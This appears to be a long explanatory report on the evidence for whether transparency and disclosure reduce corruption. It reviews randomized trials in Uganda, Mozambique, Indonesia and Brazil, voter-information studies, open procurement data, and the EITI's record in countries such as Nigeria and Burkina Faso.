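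Arkedis, Creighton and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transparency and Accountability Programs Improve Health?*, report that residents in most communities kept coming to the project's meetings and tried at least some of what they had planned. Only a minority of communities achieved a tangible improvement, and fewer still achieved more than one. A village might decide that its clinic needed a midwife at night, for instance, and then have to persuade a district office that had no money to pay for one. Residents understood the information and tried to act on it, so the programme's main failure came at a later step than in Uganda, where citizens hardly acted at all.

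### Telling voters about their politicians

Voters can remove politicians, a power patients don't have over nurses. Previous studies of giving voters information had used different methods, and journals publish striking results more readily than null ones. A research network called Evidence in Governance and Politics (EGAP) therefore coordinated seven trials of voter information under the name Metaketa. The teams agreed on their questions and analysis before they saw any data, and promised to publish whatever they found.

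Six of the trials went ahead, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) pooled the trials into a sample of 24,007 voters. Within two months of an election, the teams gave randomly chosen voters factual information about the incumbent or the incumbent's party by leaflet, text message or video. In Brazil, they told voters whether auditors had rejected the mayor's accounts, and in Benin they described how active a legislator had been compared with others.

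Learning that a mayor misused 10 percent of a budget is good news to a voter who expected 30 percent and bad news to one who expected none. Averaging the two reactions could hide both, so the researchers asked most voters beforehand what they believed and analysed the two groups separately. Voters' beliefs had almost no relation to their politicians' actual performance (a correlation of 0.05), so the campaigns could give them a lot of new information.

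| Information received | Change in votes for the incumbent, per 100 voters | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | +0.6 | −2.0 to +3.2 |
| Worse than expected | +0.4 | −2.8 to +3.5 |

Bad news should have reduced incumbents' votes, but the trials rule out an average loss of more than about three votes per 100 voters. They had an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of five votes per 100. Dunning and colleagues repeated the analysis in 18,886 ways, and bad news had a significant effect on vote choice in only 0.6 percent of them, so the null result did not depend on one choice of method. A loss of two votes per 100 remains possible and could decide a close election, but campaigners had hoped for a larger effect.

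On average, the information did not change what voters thought of their politicians' honesty or effort, so it gave them no reason to change their vote. In some of the trials, voters also did not understand the message well.

But private leaflets are a weak form of publicity. In three of the trials, some voters received the information at a public event, where they could see that their neighbours had heard it too. Good news then had a large effect, but most of it came from one trial, and bad news still had no effect. An earlier study of Brazil, where local radio spread the results of government audits, found that corrupt mayors lost votes. The Metaketa results are therefore good evidence about leaflets and text messages, but much weaker evidence about a scandal that a whole town is discussing.

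Politicians can also respond before an election. According to EGAP's *Strengthening Local Political Accountability Through Information in Uganda*, after researchers gave voters scorecards on local politicians, those politicians did their jobs better and started more development projects, but only in constituencies where they faced real competition. The effect appeared midway through the term, which suggests that politicians acted because they feared losing, much as American manufacturers cut pollution before anyone published their emissions. Total spending on projects did not change, so the average project must have been smaller. Unannounced visits to schools and health centres showed no improvement in services.

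### Open budgets and open procurement data

Uganda published only one kind of payment, but campaigners for open budgets want governments to publish their whole plans and accounts. The International Budget Partnership, a network that promotes this, runs the Open Budget Survey, which scores countries on whether they publish eight important budget documents on time and in enough detail. In the 2023 round, the average transparency score across 125 countries was 45 out of 100, below the 61 that the partnership considers the minimum for an informed public debate. The scores don't measure how governments spend money.

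*The Impacts of Fiscal Openness* (de Renzio and Wehner, 2017) reviewed 38 studies of the effects of opening government budgets. More disclosure and public participation were consistently associated with better budgets, governance and development outcomes. But only a handful of the studies showed that openness was the cause, and most of these concerned local governments. As with the EITI, selection bias may explain the pattern, since well-run governments find it easier and less embarrassing to publish their accounts.

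Government purchasing offers a better comparison. The European Union had long published notices of large public contracts, but they were hard to search until it made them available for bulk download. As with the American mine safety records, the information was already public and only became easier to use. *The Impact of Open Data on Public Procurement* (Duguay, Rauter and Samuels, 2023) compared contracts large enough for the EU database with smaller ones that it left out, before and after the change.

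After the change, the larger contracts attracted more bids and more new suppliers, and agencies paid lower prices and chose the lowest bidder more often. But suppliers also finished late more often and renegotiated the price more often after winning, especially when the supplier was new, when the project was complicated, or when the agency had judged the bids on price alone.

The later problems can cancel the saving. In an invented example, a town would have paid a familiar builder €1 million for a bridge. With more bidders, a new firm wins at €930,000, then charges another €80,000 because the ground is softer than it expected, and opens the bridge six months late. The published award price is 7 percent lower, but the town pays €10,000 more in total. Duguay and colleagues do not claim that the average saving disappeared, but their results mean that the award price is a poor measure of whether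 open data improved spending. An official who expects journalists to compare award prices also has a reason to take the cheapest bid, even from a doubtful supplier, much as hospitals may turn away very sick patients to protect their published figures.

### Why the later effects were smaller

Disclosure increased the money that reached Ugandan schools and lowered prices in European contracts. But the earliest trials and campaigns reported the largest effects, and attempts to repeat them in health care and elections have mostly had weaker results. Chance probably explains some of this decline. Suppose a programme really cuts child deaths by 15 percent, but a trial with 50 clinics would need to measure a cut of at least 25 percent for the result to be statistically significant. Any significant result from that trial would overstate the effect. If journals and donors pay attention mainly to significant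 results, the first study to become famous will be one of these overestimates, and a larger trial will seem to fail even if the programme works just as well. Raffler and colleagues' trial estimated a fall of 11 deaths out of 61, or 18 percent, which is consistent with this explanation but also with no effect.

Raffler and colleagues compared six trials of similar health programmes and prefer a different explanation, that clinics had more room to improve where more children were dying.

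| Place and starting year | Deaths under five per 1,000 births beforehand | More pressure from citizens | More use of clinics | Fewer child deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | Unclear |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | No |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | Not reported |
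| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | Not reported |

"Yes" means a statistically significant effect. The Indian result for deaths is unclear because Raffler and colleagues describe it as a success in their text but not in their table. The trial in Sierra Leone is the best evidence for their explanation. It came eight years after the first Ugandan trial and also found fewer deaths, so the first result was probably not just luck. However, six trials can't settle the question because these places differ in many ways besides child mortality. In their own trial, Raffler and colleagues found a significant fall in deaths where child mortality had been highest, but they added some of the cutoffs for "highest" after registering their plan.

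The results in the table also challenge the original theory, because only the first trial found that citizens put more pressure on their clinics. In Sierra Leone and India, more people used the clinics, perhaps because the meetings reminded them that care was available or made them trust the staff. If so, the programmes worked partly by advertising health care, which has little to do with holding anyone to account and brings less benefit where more sick people already go to a clinic.

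The same argument about room to improve applies to money. When four fifths of a school grant goes missing, a head teacher can tell from the amount printed in a newspaper that something is wrong, but a loss of 5 percent could be a late payment or a clerical error. Conditions have also changed since the early successes. Raffler and colleagues note that by 2020 child mortality in the typical African country was much closer to Uganda's 2014 level than to its 2004 level. The disappointing trials are therefore probably the better guide to what a new programme of this kind would achieve there.

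## Does disclosure work without people able to use it?

In Raffler and colleagues' trial, residents near Ugandan clinics had a report card but no way to punish nurses who neglected their work. Many researchers conclude from cases like this that published information changes conduct only where people can understand it and have the freedom and power to act on it. A comparison of 107 countries and a large experiment in Mozambique both support this conclusion. The experiment also suggests that corruption can get worse when information reaches only the powerful. Officials can act on published information as well as ordinary citizens can, and in the clearest cases from mining they used it to make licensing decisions.

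### Why people may not act on information

Kolstad and Wiig (2009), in *Is Transparency the Key to Reducing Corruption in Resource-Rich Countries?*, argue that access to information reduces corruption only if people can also process it and have the ability and incentive to act on it. They compare Angola and Liberia. The press became freer in both countries after their civil wars, but corruption scores improved only in Liberia, where citizens had also gained more power to hold the government to account. The comparison mainly illustrates the argument, because it covers only two countries and the scores again measure perceived corruption.

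The incentive to act depends on who bears the loss. Kolstad and Wiig cite an experiment by Benjamin Olken on village road projects in Indonesia. Where more villagers took part in overseeing a project, officials stole less of the villagers' wages but stole more building materials, which nearly offset the reduction. Suppose that complaining to the district office takes time and trouble worth $5 to a villager. A worker who has lost $20 in wages will complain. If officials steal $2,000 worth of cement from a village of 1,000 people, each villager loses $2, so nobody complains, although the theft is a hundred times larger.

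A million missing from national oil revenue costs each citizen almost nothing. Kolstad and Wiig therefore doubt that publishing national totals, as the EITI did at the time, will prompt many people to act. They suggest publishing what each district or person is entitled to instead, as Uganda did with its school grants. This is also risky, because citizens often find it easier to unite behind demands for subsidies and government jobs than for better public services, and politicians can buy support with such favours.

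Some bribes also go unreported because both parties gain, as when an oil company bribes a tax official to accept inflated costs. More openness can help the company by revealing which official to bribe. Kolstad and Wiig cite a theoretical paper by Mehmet Bac in which a small increase in transparency can raise corruption for this reason, while a large one lowers it because the risk of detection grows faster than the opportunities for bribery.

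Kolstad and Wiig also tested whether press freedom protects resource-rich countries from slow growth, and found no statistically significant effect in 84 countries. They conclude that transparency is probably not the key to the resource curse. However, their estimate was positive but so imprecise (2.47, with a standard error of 1.64) that the data are compatible with anything from no protection to a good deal of it.

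Lindstedt and Naurin (2005), in *Transparency and Corruption*, divide the process into three stages. Transparency means anyone who looks for the information can find it. Publicity means a broad audience has learned it, which requires newspapers and readers with enough education. Accountability means the wrongdoer is punished, usually in court or at an election. In their model, an official takes a bribe if its benefit exceeds the probability of being held accountable multiplied by the severity of the punishment.

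Suppose a bribe is worth $10,000 and the punishment would cost the official $50,000. Once a journalist has the facts, the story has a 0.5 chance of reaching the public. The table shows the expected cost of taking the bribe in four countries.

| | Voters or courts punish 20% of exposed officials | Voters or courts punish 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists can get the facts in 30% of cases | $1,500 | $4,500 |
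| Journalists can get the facts in 90% of cases | $4,500 | $13,500 |

The expected cost exceeds the $10,000 bribe only in the last country. Tripling either journalists' access to the facts or the rate of punishment doesn't stop the bribe on its own, but tripling both does, so an evaluator who tested either reform alone would conclude that it was useless.

Jonathan Fox, a political scientist, made a similar argument about government agencies. His 2007 paper, as summarised in Zúñiga's *Does more transparency improve accountability?* (2018), distinguishes "clear" transparency, which gives reliable information on how an institution behaves and who is responsible, from "opaque" transparency, which reveals neither. Fox argues that clear information can help make an institution answer questions about its conduct, but that punishing it takes more than information. In later work he called the two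 missing elements "voice", citizens' ability to press their demands together, and "teeth", the state's ability to respond and punish.

Reforms required English councils to publish every transaction above £500, and citizens were supposed to judge the councils from gigabytes of raw data without help from professional auditors. The disclosure was opaque because most people could not understand the data.

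Zúñiga offers two cases against Fox's view that information does not by itself lead to punishment. In Bangladesh, 25 million pupils began the 2001 school year without textbooks. Transparency International's local branch investigated, and the government then sued the institutions responsible. In Switzerland, journalists obtained documents showing that an agency had awarded more than 40 public contracts without competitive bidding, and a manager resigned. But both countries already had some voice, since people outside the government were free to investigate and publicise the problem, and some teeth, since the state was able and willing to respond. The cases therefore fit Fox's broader theory quite well.

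### A test across 107 countries

Lindstedt and Naurin tested their model on 107 countries. They used press freedom as their measure of transparency, the quality of elections as their measure of accountability, and expected years of schooling as a condition for publicity. They put every measure on a scale from 0 to 10, with 10 for the most corrupt country. Leaving aside their controls for income and the rule of law, they estimated:

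effect of one more point of press freedom on corruption = 0.15 − 0.08 × (score for free elections)

Lindstedt and Naurin found that the link between press freedom and lower corruption is stronger where elections are freer. In a country with no free elections, more press freedom goes with slightly more corruption, though the difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each point of press freedom goes with 0.25 points less corruption in a country that scores 5 for elections, and 0.65 points less in one that scores 10. They could be reasonably sure that the effect was real only where elections scored above 6.

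The link between elections and corruption also depended on press freedom. Where the press had no freedom, countries with better elections were more corrupt. Better elections went with less corruption only once the press freedom score passed about 5. This may help explain why earlier researchers found that new democracies were often more corrupt than dictatorships.

Education mattered at least as much as free elections. Each extra point on the schooling score strengthened the effect of press freedom on corruption by 0.15, and the effect was clear only in countries that scored above about 4. When Lindstedt and Naurin considered schooling and elections together, press freedom had no detectable effect in countries with very little schooling, however free their elections were. In highly educated countries, press freedom was associated with less corruption even where elections were not free.

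Aymo Brunetti and Beatrice Weder had earlier estimated that a press as free as Norway's would reduce corruption in Nigeria to about the level of Belgium, which ranked 26th. Lindstedt and Naurin calculated that, because Nigeria's elections were weak, the country would rise only from 108th place to about 81st, Albania's rank, and they could not be confident that it would move at all.

The study compares countries at a single point in time, so it cannot show that a freer press caused the lower corruption. More education strengthened the press but, on balance, was associated with more corruption, and Lindstedt and Naurin say they do not know why.

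The study is also only indirect evidence about disclosure, since it uses press freedom, which reflects what journalists can find out rather than what governments publish. Lindstedt and Naurin chose this measure because very few corrupt acts appear in public archives. In the version published in 2010, they distinguished between information the discloser controls and information a free press obtains, and found that the discloser's information reduced corruption less. Mross, in *Fighting the curse*, also lists the origin of information among the factors that mattered in that version. EITI reports consist largely of what companies and governments choose to hand over, so their effect is probably weaker than that of a free press.

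### News of a gas discovery in Mozambique

Armand, Coutts and colleagues (2020), in *Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?*, ran the best test of what happens when information reaches some people and not others. They studied 206 communities in Cabo Delgado, a poor and mostly rural province in northern Mozambique. From 2010, companies had found one of the world's largest new gas fields off its coast. In March and April 2017, a campaign explained the discovery, the extraction plans and local people's legal rights. In some randomly chosen communities, it informed only the village or neighbourhood chief. In others, it informed both the chief and the citizens, through public meetings and home visits. In some of the communities where citizens were informed, they also met to discuss how the community should spend future gas money. The campaign did not reach the remaining communities.

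Much of the evidence in a 2018 draft by Armand and colleagues comes from what people did rather than what they said. The researchers gave chiefs zinc sheets for a community roof and money for meetings, then checked what happened to both. They also asked the chiefs to appoint a community task force. They held an auction for a meeting with a district administrator to measure how much people would pay for influence, and invited citizens to send in postcards demanding accountability. They took data on violence from their own surveys and international conflict databases.

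Where only the chiefs were informed, the probability that some of the money entrusted to them for a community activity went missing was 28 percentage points higher. These chiefs also became more tolerant of corruption and appointed less qualified people. Citizens in these communities reported more contact with influential people and bid more for meetings with the administrators, perhaps because people close to the chief expected a share of the gas money.

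Where citizens were informed too, they organised more, trusted others more and demanded more from their leaders. Violence fell relative to communities that received nothing, both in a database compiled from news reports and in the survey. The 2018 draft found no clear difference between communities that only received information and those that also held discussions, so the discussions may have added little.

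These results should worry anyone who publishes data that only a few people will read. Mozambique's newspapers reach mainly the elites of the largest cities, so a technical report on a ministry's website is legally public but may reach much the same people as the campaign for chiefs. Still, the experiment involved local chiefs and small sums, before any gas revenue had arrived. It didn't test whether informed villagers could restrain ministers who handle billions. The provincial government also sponsored the campaign and had to approve its content, so the results don't show how officials would react to information that embarrassed them. The fall in violence was a difference between communities, so it is weak evidence about the province as a whole, where an Islamist insurgency began in October 2017.

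The experiment suggests that people can use information even where institutions are weak. Freedom House rated Mozambique only "partly free", and although chiefs there usually win their posts in elections, the ruling party can strongly influence the outcome. Schnell (2023) reviewed research from several disciplines in *To Know Is To Act?* and similarly found that citizens in countries with weak institutions react to information about corruption, and are more likely to react when it circulates widely. Campaigners in such countries therefore have reason to spend money on spreading information as well as on getting it published.

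### Who reads resource data?

Nigeria publishes more about its oil than the EITI requires. Its national body, NEITI, audits payments, the volume of oil pumped, and the procedures of the agencies that license companies and collect taxes. But *The dark side of transparency* (Ejiogu, Ejiogu and Ambituuni, 2018) found that the public and campaign groups largely ignored the audit reports because they could not understand them. People used the reports when somebody reminded them that the reports existed and explained how they could contribute to public debate. Past corruption inside NEITI had also made readers distrust it. NEITI's own head, Waziri Adio, asked how much Nigerians knew about the industry and whether they were "asking the right questions".

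Nigerian legislators do read the reports, though late. In August 2026 the Senate's public accounts committee gave four oil and gas companies 48 hours to appear and answer questions about the audits for 2021, 2022 and 2023. In THISDAYLIVE's *Extractives* (2026), the columnist Oke Epia writes that such ultimatums are common in Nigeria and that newspapers rarely report what happens after the deadline. The Senate and the state oil company were also blaming each other over trillions of naira allegedly missing from the company's accounts. Epia argues that disclosure can divert attention from accountability. This is one columnist's opinion, but the country it describes has, in Fox's terms, plenty of information, some voice and few teeth.

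In Argentina, the disclosed information covers the wrong level of government. The provinces own the oil, gas and minerals on land and award most of the concessions, but Voconiq and Square Circle found in a 2022 case study that the provinces were not taking part in the EITI. Interviewees also said that mining revenue goes into general funds and that it is hard to find out what local governments do with it. The latest EITI data then covered 2018. Even a well-educated and determined resident of a mining town could not have learned from the EITI report what happened to last year's royalties.

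The Opening Extractives programme tried to create users for ownership data by training officials, journalists and campaigners. The EITI and Open Ownership, a group that promotes openness about who owns companies, ran it from 2021 to 2025. They also worked in 12 countries to publish the names of extractive companies' beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control or profit from them. Iida, Kendall and Jahidi (2025), in *Final Independent Evaluation of the Opening Extractives Programme*, report that nine of the countries proposed or passed laws on beneficial ownership, and that more than 80 percent of survey respondents thought the programme had met its goals where they worked.

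Iida and colleagues describe two decisions about mining licences. In Armenia, officials who had attended the training checked a company's application for an exploration licence against the national register of owners. They found that some of the data in the application came from a firm without the required registration, and rejected it. In Ghana, the campaign group Northern Patriots in Research and Advocacy discovered that several owners of Cassius Mining had criminal records in Australia, which under Ghanaian law barred them from doing business. The minister told the licensing agency not to renew the company's licence.

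The Ghanaian case is weaker evidence for the training than the evaluation implies. Iida and colleagues date the minister's instruction to 2020, but the programme's activities began in 2021. The head of the campaign group published his article in December 2022, after attending the workshops. The training may have helped him publicise the case and take it to the police and the justice ministry, but it can't have caused a decision the minister had already made. Iida and colleagues also caution that much of their evidence is self-reported and that they could not always link results to the programme. Participants told them that one-off training sessions had little effect, and longer training depends on donors. The United States withdrew its funding in early 2025, and some planned activities stopped.

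In both cases, an official with the power to refuse a licence received a specific fact about a specific company. The official had a legal reason to act on it and could do so without a public campaign. Knowing who owns a company is useful in this way because it bears on a decision that somebody has to make anyway, which is rarely true of a national revenue total.

Readers abroad can also make up for weak scrutiny at home. Fear of foreign campaigners probably explains some of the higher payments that Rauter found. But a foreign newspaper has less power over the officials who receive the money, because those officials don't depend on its readers for customers, investors or votes.

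### When governments restrict the users

The EITI requires member governments to let campaign groups take part freely, because its committees and reports are of little use if critics are sent to prison. The EITI has lost members over this rule. World Politics Review's *Transparency at the Crossroads for Extractive Industries* lists Azerbaijan among the first eleven countries that the EITI rated fully compliant. Azerbaijan's government later restricted the funding and activities of campaign groups. The EITI's board suspended the country for this in March 2017, and Azerbaijan left the next day.

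After Azerbaijan's departure, British law still requires BP, which operates the country's largest oil fields, to publish its payments there. But Azerbaijanis lost the committee where campaigners could question officials about the money, and the payment reports do not replace it.

The Philippines followed a similar course for a time. Voconiq and Square Circle's case study attributes the EITI's early success there to a strong committee of officials, companies and campaigners, but describes civic space, meaning people's freedom to organise and criticise, as under threat by 2022. But weak government does not always lead to repression. The same evaluators found that civic space had improved in the Democratic Republic of the Congo despite the continuing conflict.

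If the EITI tolerates such countries, it lends them respectability. Ejiogu and colleagues found that Nigeria's audits helped to legitimise weak and corrupt record-keeping in the agencies that supplied the figures, and a government that jails its critics has even more to gain from the EITI's approval. But if the EITI suspends these countries, it may end the only regular publication about their oil or gold, as well as meetings that gave campaigners some protection. Insisting on civic space makes more sense if the theories of Fox and of Lindstedt and Naurin are right, because figures that nobody can safely use would have done little good. The case for tolerance is stronger if figures published now could help a later government or a foreign court to recover stolen money.

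Burkina Faso is the latest country to leave the EITI. According to Ghana MMA's *Burkina Faso quits global mining transparency body* (2026), its finance minister, Aboubakar Nacanabo, wrote to the EITI's chair on 3 December 2026, and the EITI announced the withdrawal the next day. The country had been a member for 17 years and received a moderate score in 2023. It has been under military rule since 2022, and the government dissolved all political parties earlier in 2026.

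Nacanabo's two reasons were that the EITI had drifted since 2023 from its original task of matching company payments with state receipts, and that its remarks about civic freedom and the curbs on some Western broadcasters were unfounded. His complaint about drift has some merit, and participants elsewhere told Voconiq and Square Circle something similar. But the remarks he objected to were about whether Burkinabè citizens and journalists can use the figures, and if nobody can use them, even a perfect comparison of payments with receipts would embarrass nobody.

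On the day of the letter, the cabinet approved a replacement, the Permanent Secretariat for Transparency in the Extractive Sector. It will trace income from mining and check whether companies meet their tax and environmental obligations and follow rules on using local workers and suppliers. It will report to the President and the Prime Minister. The cabinet paper does not say whether companies and campaign groups will have seats on it, as they did under the EITI.

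The secretariat could still do some good. A government that wants more money from foreign mining companies has a strong incentive to check what they pay, and it has the power to punish them. Burkina Faso produced 94 tonnes of gold in 2025. A study done through the national EITI process estimated that illicit financial flows linked to five minerals totaled $4.93 billion between 2012 and 2021, of which gold made up 61 percent, or about $3 billion. Officials who answer to the President may be able to recover some of that money if companies took most of it out of the country, but the secretariat will be reporting to the superiors of any officials who helped them.

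## Does disclosure work without someone checking it?

Burkina Faso's finance minister wanted the EITI to return to reconciliation, which means matching company payments with state receipts. This is one of three ways to check published figures. An outsider can compare what two parties report, assess whether an organisation followed a procedure, or audit the underlying facts, for example by digging holes in a road to see how much gravel it contains. The EITI relies mainly on the first two, but the best evidence on checking comes from audits of the facts. In Indonesia, the certainty of a government audit cut the money missing from village road projects by about 30 percent. In Brazil, previously audited towns committed about 8 percent fewer acts of corruption. In both countries the public also learned what the auditors found, so publication may explain part of the effect.

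### Comparing what two sides report

Suppose a mining company reports that it paid a government $100 million in a year, and the treasury reports that it received $92 million. The independent administrator asks both for a list of individual payments. The company sent $5 million on 30 December, and the treasury recorded it in January. Another $2 million went to a provincial government whose accounts the treasury doesn't keep. The company describes the last $1 million as a licence fee, but the treasury has no record of receiving it. If the company has a receipt, someone in the licensing office may have kept the money. If not, the company may have overstated its payments. The administrator can publish the gap but can't search an office, so the police or a state auditor would have to pursue it.

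Suppose the same company buys a licence worth $50 million for only $20 million, after sending a minister $2 million through a foreign bank. The company and the treasury both report $20 million, so the figures match, although the public has lost $30 million and neither side has recorded the bribe. The figures would also match if the company understated how much ore it dug up, because the treasury would receive the same reduced royalty that the company paid. To find these losses, someone has to value the licence or measure the ore. Reconciliation mainly catches money that disappears between the company and the treasury, and a year without gaps may mean only that the theft happened before the payment.

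Thresholds also limit what a reconciliation covers. Germany's EITI committee, which includes companies, adopted the limits in the country's payment-disclosure law, including a €100,000 minimum that the EITI standard does not set, according to D-EITI's *Public reports*. If five large companies each paid the state €10 million and 200 gravel pits each paid €90,000, the published figures would cover €50 million of the €68 million total, or 74 percent. That may be harmless in Germany, but in a country where most smuggling happens at small gold mines, a threshold based on size would leave out the payments that most need checking.

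Germany no longer reconciles payments. At the request of the EITI's board, it tried another method in its third and fourth reports and kept it. The administrator now studies how state offices collect taxes and royalties and assesses the risk of error. This makes sense where past reconciliations found few discrepancies and the tax offices are trustworthy, but it would be a poor choice where officials are the main suspects, because the check would depend on their own description of how they work.

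### What a Validation score measures

In validation, assessors mostly check whether a country has run its EITI programme as the standard requires. They consult officials, companies, campaigners, journalists and people who live near the mines. An outside reviewer of an AI developer might likewise check whether the company followed its own safety rules without checking whether its test results were accurate.

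Liberia received an EITI score of 80 out of 100 in July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Earns 'Very Good' Eiti Rating* (2026). The assessors praised its online data, simplified contract summaries and materials in local languages. They said campaign groups increasingly used EITI data for research and fact-checking. But they found inconsistencies in some production and revenue figures and recommended stronger systems for checking the data. They also cited a civil society analysis that found a $2.7 billion discrepancy between reported mineral exports and imports, which raised concerns about smuggling.

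That $2.7 billion discrepancy is about 18 times the $152 million that the Liberian government earned from natural resources in 2023. The comparison is rough, because the $2.7 billion is the value of goods, not taxes, and may cover several years. Import prices also usually include shipping. But the campaigners' analysis was a kind of reconciliation too. It pointed to a problem that comparing company payments with treasury receipts would miss, because smugglers report nothing to either side.

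A country can score high despite doubtful data because the score covers much more than data. The material it submits for Validation deals with transparency, stakeholder engagement, and outcomes and impact. In a hypothetical case with equal weights, a country that scores 90 for engagement, 90 for outcomes and 60 for the quality of its disclosures would get 80 overall. The broad score has some value, since an audit of the accounts would not reveal that campaigners were afraid to attend meetings. But a score of 80 does not mean that the revenue figures are 80 percent reliable or that the government is fairly honest.

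Nigeria's latest Validation began on 1 July 2026, and assessors visited from 10 to 14 August. AllAfrica's *Global Eiti Assessors Arrive Nigeria for 2026 Validation Exercise* (2026) lists the National Assembly and anti-corruption agencies among the groups they planned to consult. AllAfrica's *Eiti Assessors Leave Nigeria, Laud Improved Extractive Sector Transparency* (2026) reports that at the end of the visit they praised Nigeria for publishing more data directly and quickly, and that one of them called a public hearing on the national audits "unique and innovative". The press got these remarks from a statement by NEITI, the Nigerian body under assessment, before the assessors had written their draft report. They planned to present the final report in October.

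### What Nigeria's auditors found and the state collected

NEITI's audits go further than reconciliation, but NEITI is not fully independent, because the Secretary to the Government of the Federation chairs its board. Its audits for 2021 to 2023 still prompted a Senate inquiry.

During that inquiry, the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, which investigates and prosecutes financial crime, announced it had recovered more than ₦115 billion and $81 million in unpaid levies from oil companies (Tsan, 2026, *EFCC recovers N115bn, $81m NDDC debts from oil companies*). The companies owed the money to the Niger Delta Development Commission, which funds development in the main oil region. Nigerian Eye's *EFCC Recovers N115bn Statutory Levies from Oil Firms* (2026) mentions 43 companies and debts between 2021 and 2023.

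It is hard to say how much of the recovered money resulted from the audits. NEITI can identify an unpaid levy, but the crimes commission has the power to collect it and might have pursued some of these companies anyway. Other findings were still in dispute. THISDAY's *NEITI Audit Pitches Finance Ministry Against NNPCL Over $3bn Loan* (2026) describes a conflict between the finance ministry and the state oil company over the loan and $722.6 million in dividends from liquefied natural gas.

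In September, a panel of the House of Representatives promised to make the state oil company and fuel marketers account for ₦432 billion in debts raised in audit reports, though these may not have been NEITI's. According to *Reps panel vows to make NNPC, oil marketers account for ₦432bn debt* (Ogundapo, 2026), the panel still planned to examine the basis of the debts, how much the companies had already paid, and what regulators had done to collect the rest. An audit finding of this kind is closer to an initial claim than to a settled debt. Similarly, the state seems to have recovered only a small part of the money that Nigeria's earlier audits reported missing.

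### Audits and citizen meetings in Indonesia

None of the Nigerian cases shows what companies would have paid without an audit. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, could measure the effect of audits because he chose at random who would face one. He studied 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money, at an average cost of about $8,900. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. Before construction began, officials in the selected villages learned that the agency would definitely audit them.

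Olken also tested citizen oversight. Project leaders had to explain their spending at village meetings before they could receive the next instalment, but few people went without an invitation, and the village head usually decided whom to invite. In some randomly chosen villages, Olken's team handed out 300 or 500 invitations. In others it also included anonymous comment forms with the invitations and read out a summary of the replies.

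Olken measured the missing money from physical evidence instead of asking people how corrupt their officials were. After workers finished each road, engineers dug ten holes in it to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The team also built four short test roads to learn how much material gets lost when nobody steals any. He then compared what each road should have cost with what the village said it had spent.

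In villages without the audit announcement, 27.7 percent of the road money was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit. Olken puts the effect at about eight percentage points. One estimate for roads alone, which compares only villages in the same area, is 4.8 points and not statistically significant. But when he includes culverts and other small works beside the roads, every estimate is about nine points, so the main result is fairly secure. According to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, the savings more than justified the cost of the audits.

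The invitations brought about 15 more people to each meeting, an increase of roughly 40 percent. But missing money fell by only 1.5 to 3 points, a change not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates are imprecise enough that, within the usual margin of error, the invitations could have cut missing money by as much as nine points, about the same as the audits, or increased it by three. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the meetings didn't work, though it is good evidence that the audits did.

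The invitations did reduce missing wages, by 14 to 22 percentage points. Kolstad and Wiig attribute the small overall effect to officials who stole more materials instead, but Olken's estimates show almost no change in missing materials. A simpler explanation is that unskilled labour made up only about a fifth of road spending, so even a 20-point drop in missing wages reduces total missing spending by only about four points.

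Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were certain to be audited. Auditors found a problem in 90 percent of villages, but most of the problems were in the paperwork, such as badly kept ledgers or purchases made without competing bids, and would rarely be enough to convict anyone. However, the share of money missing was about 5.5 percentage points lower where the auditors' score for administration was one standard deviation better. Checks on procedure can therefore reveal something about theft, at least when auditors inspect the documents themselves.

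Some officials may also have changed how they benefited. In villages where an audit was announced, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Among all households, 30 percent got such work. The auditors did not examine who got the jobs. Olken thinks the extra hiring of relatives was probably favouritism, but he says officials who feared an audit may have hired people they trusted.

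### Published audits in Brazil

In 2003 the Brazilian federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each town for a week or two, passed their reports to prosecutors and the local council, and published the main findings online and through the media.

In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan used the lottery to study how voters react to audit results. Of the 373 towns they studied, all with mayors who could run again in October 2004, the government audited 205 and released the results before the election. It audited the other 168 and released their results afterwards. Because the lottery decided the timing, Ferraz and Finan could compare mayors whose voters could have heard about a bad report before the election with mayors whose equally bad reports came out later.

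On average, early release made no significant difference. Re-election was 3.6 percentage points less likely, with a standard error of 5.3. As in the Metaketa trials, however, the average could hide opposite reactions to good and bad news. Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, leaving aside their controls, is:

change in the chance of re-election, in percentage points = 6.8 − 7.0 × (number of corruption violations in the report)

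Roughly 40 percent of mayors won re-election when their reports were not released early. Early release raised a mayor's chance of re-election by about seven percentage points if the report showed no violations and made no difference if it showed one. It lowered the chance by about seven points for two violations and about 14 for three. Local radio strengthened both effects. In towns with one AM station, early release lowered the chance by 11 points for two violations and raised it by 17 for a clean report.

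The evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The slope of 7.0 is significant only at the 10 percent level, and Ferraz and Finan left out 11 towns with more than five violations to get it. With those towns included, it falls to 3.8 and is no longer significant. The lottery also did not decide which towns had a radio station, but the radio result held when the researchers allowed for differences in education, population, political competition and other factors.

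Opposition candidates also used the reports in their campaigns, so voters could hear the same information from several people, unlike most voters who received private leaflets in the Metaketa trials.

### Why later corruption fell

In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) measured later corruption directly, because voting out a corrupt mayor does not guarantee that the next one will steal less. In each audit lottery from 2006 to 2013, they compared towns facing their second or third audit with towns facing their first. Auditors found 7.9 percent fewer acts of corruption in the towns that had been audited before, but no significant difference in mismanagement, such as badly completed forms.

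This would save relatively little. The average town received 15 million reais a year from the federal government, and auditors found that about 30 percent of the funds they examined had been diverted. If that share holds for all the money, about 4.5 million reais was diverted each year. Saving 7.9 percent of that would recover about 355,000 reais, or 2.4 percent of the transfers.

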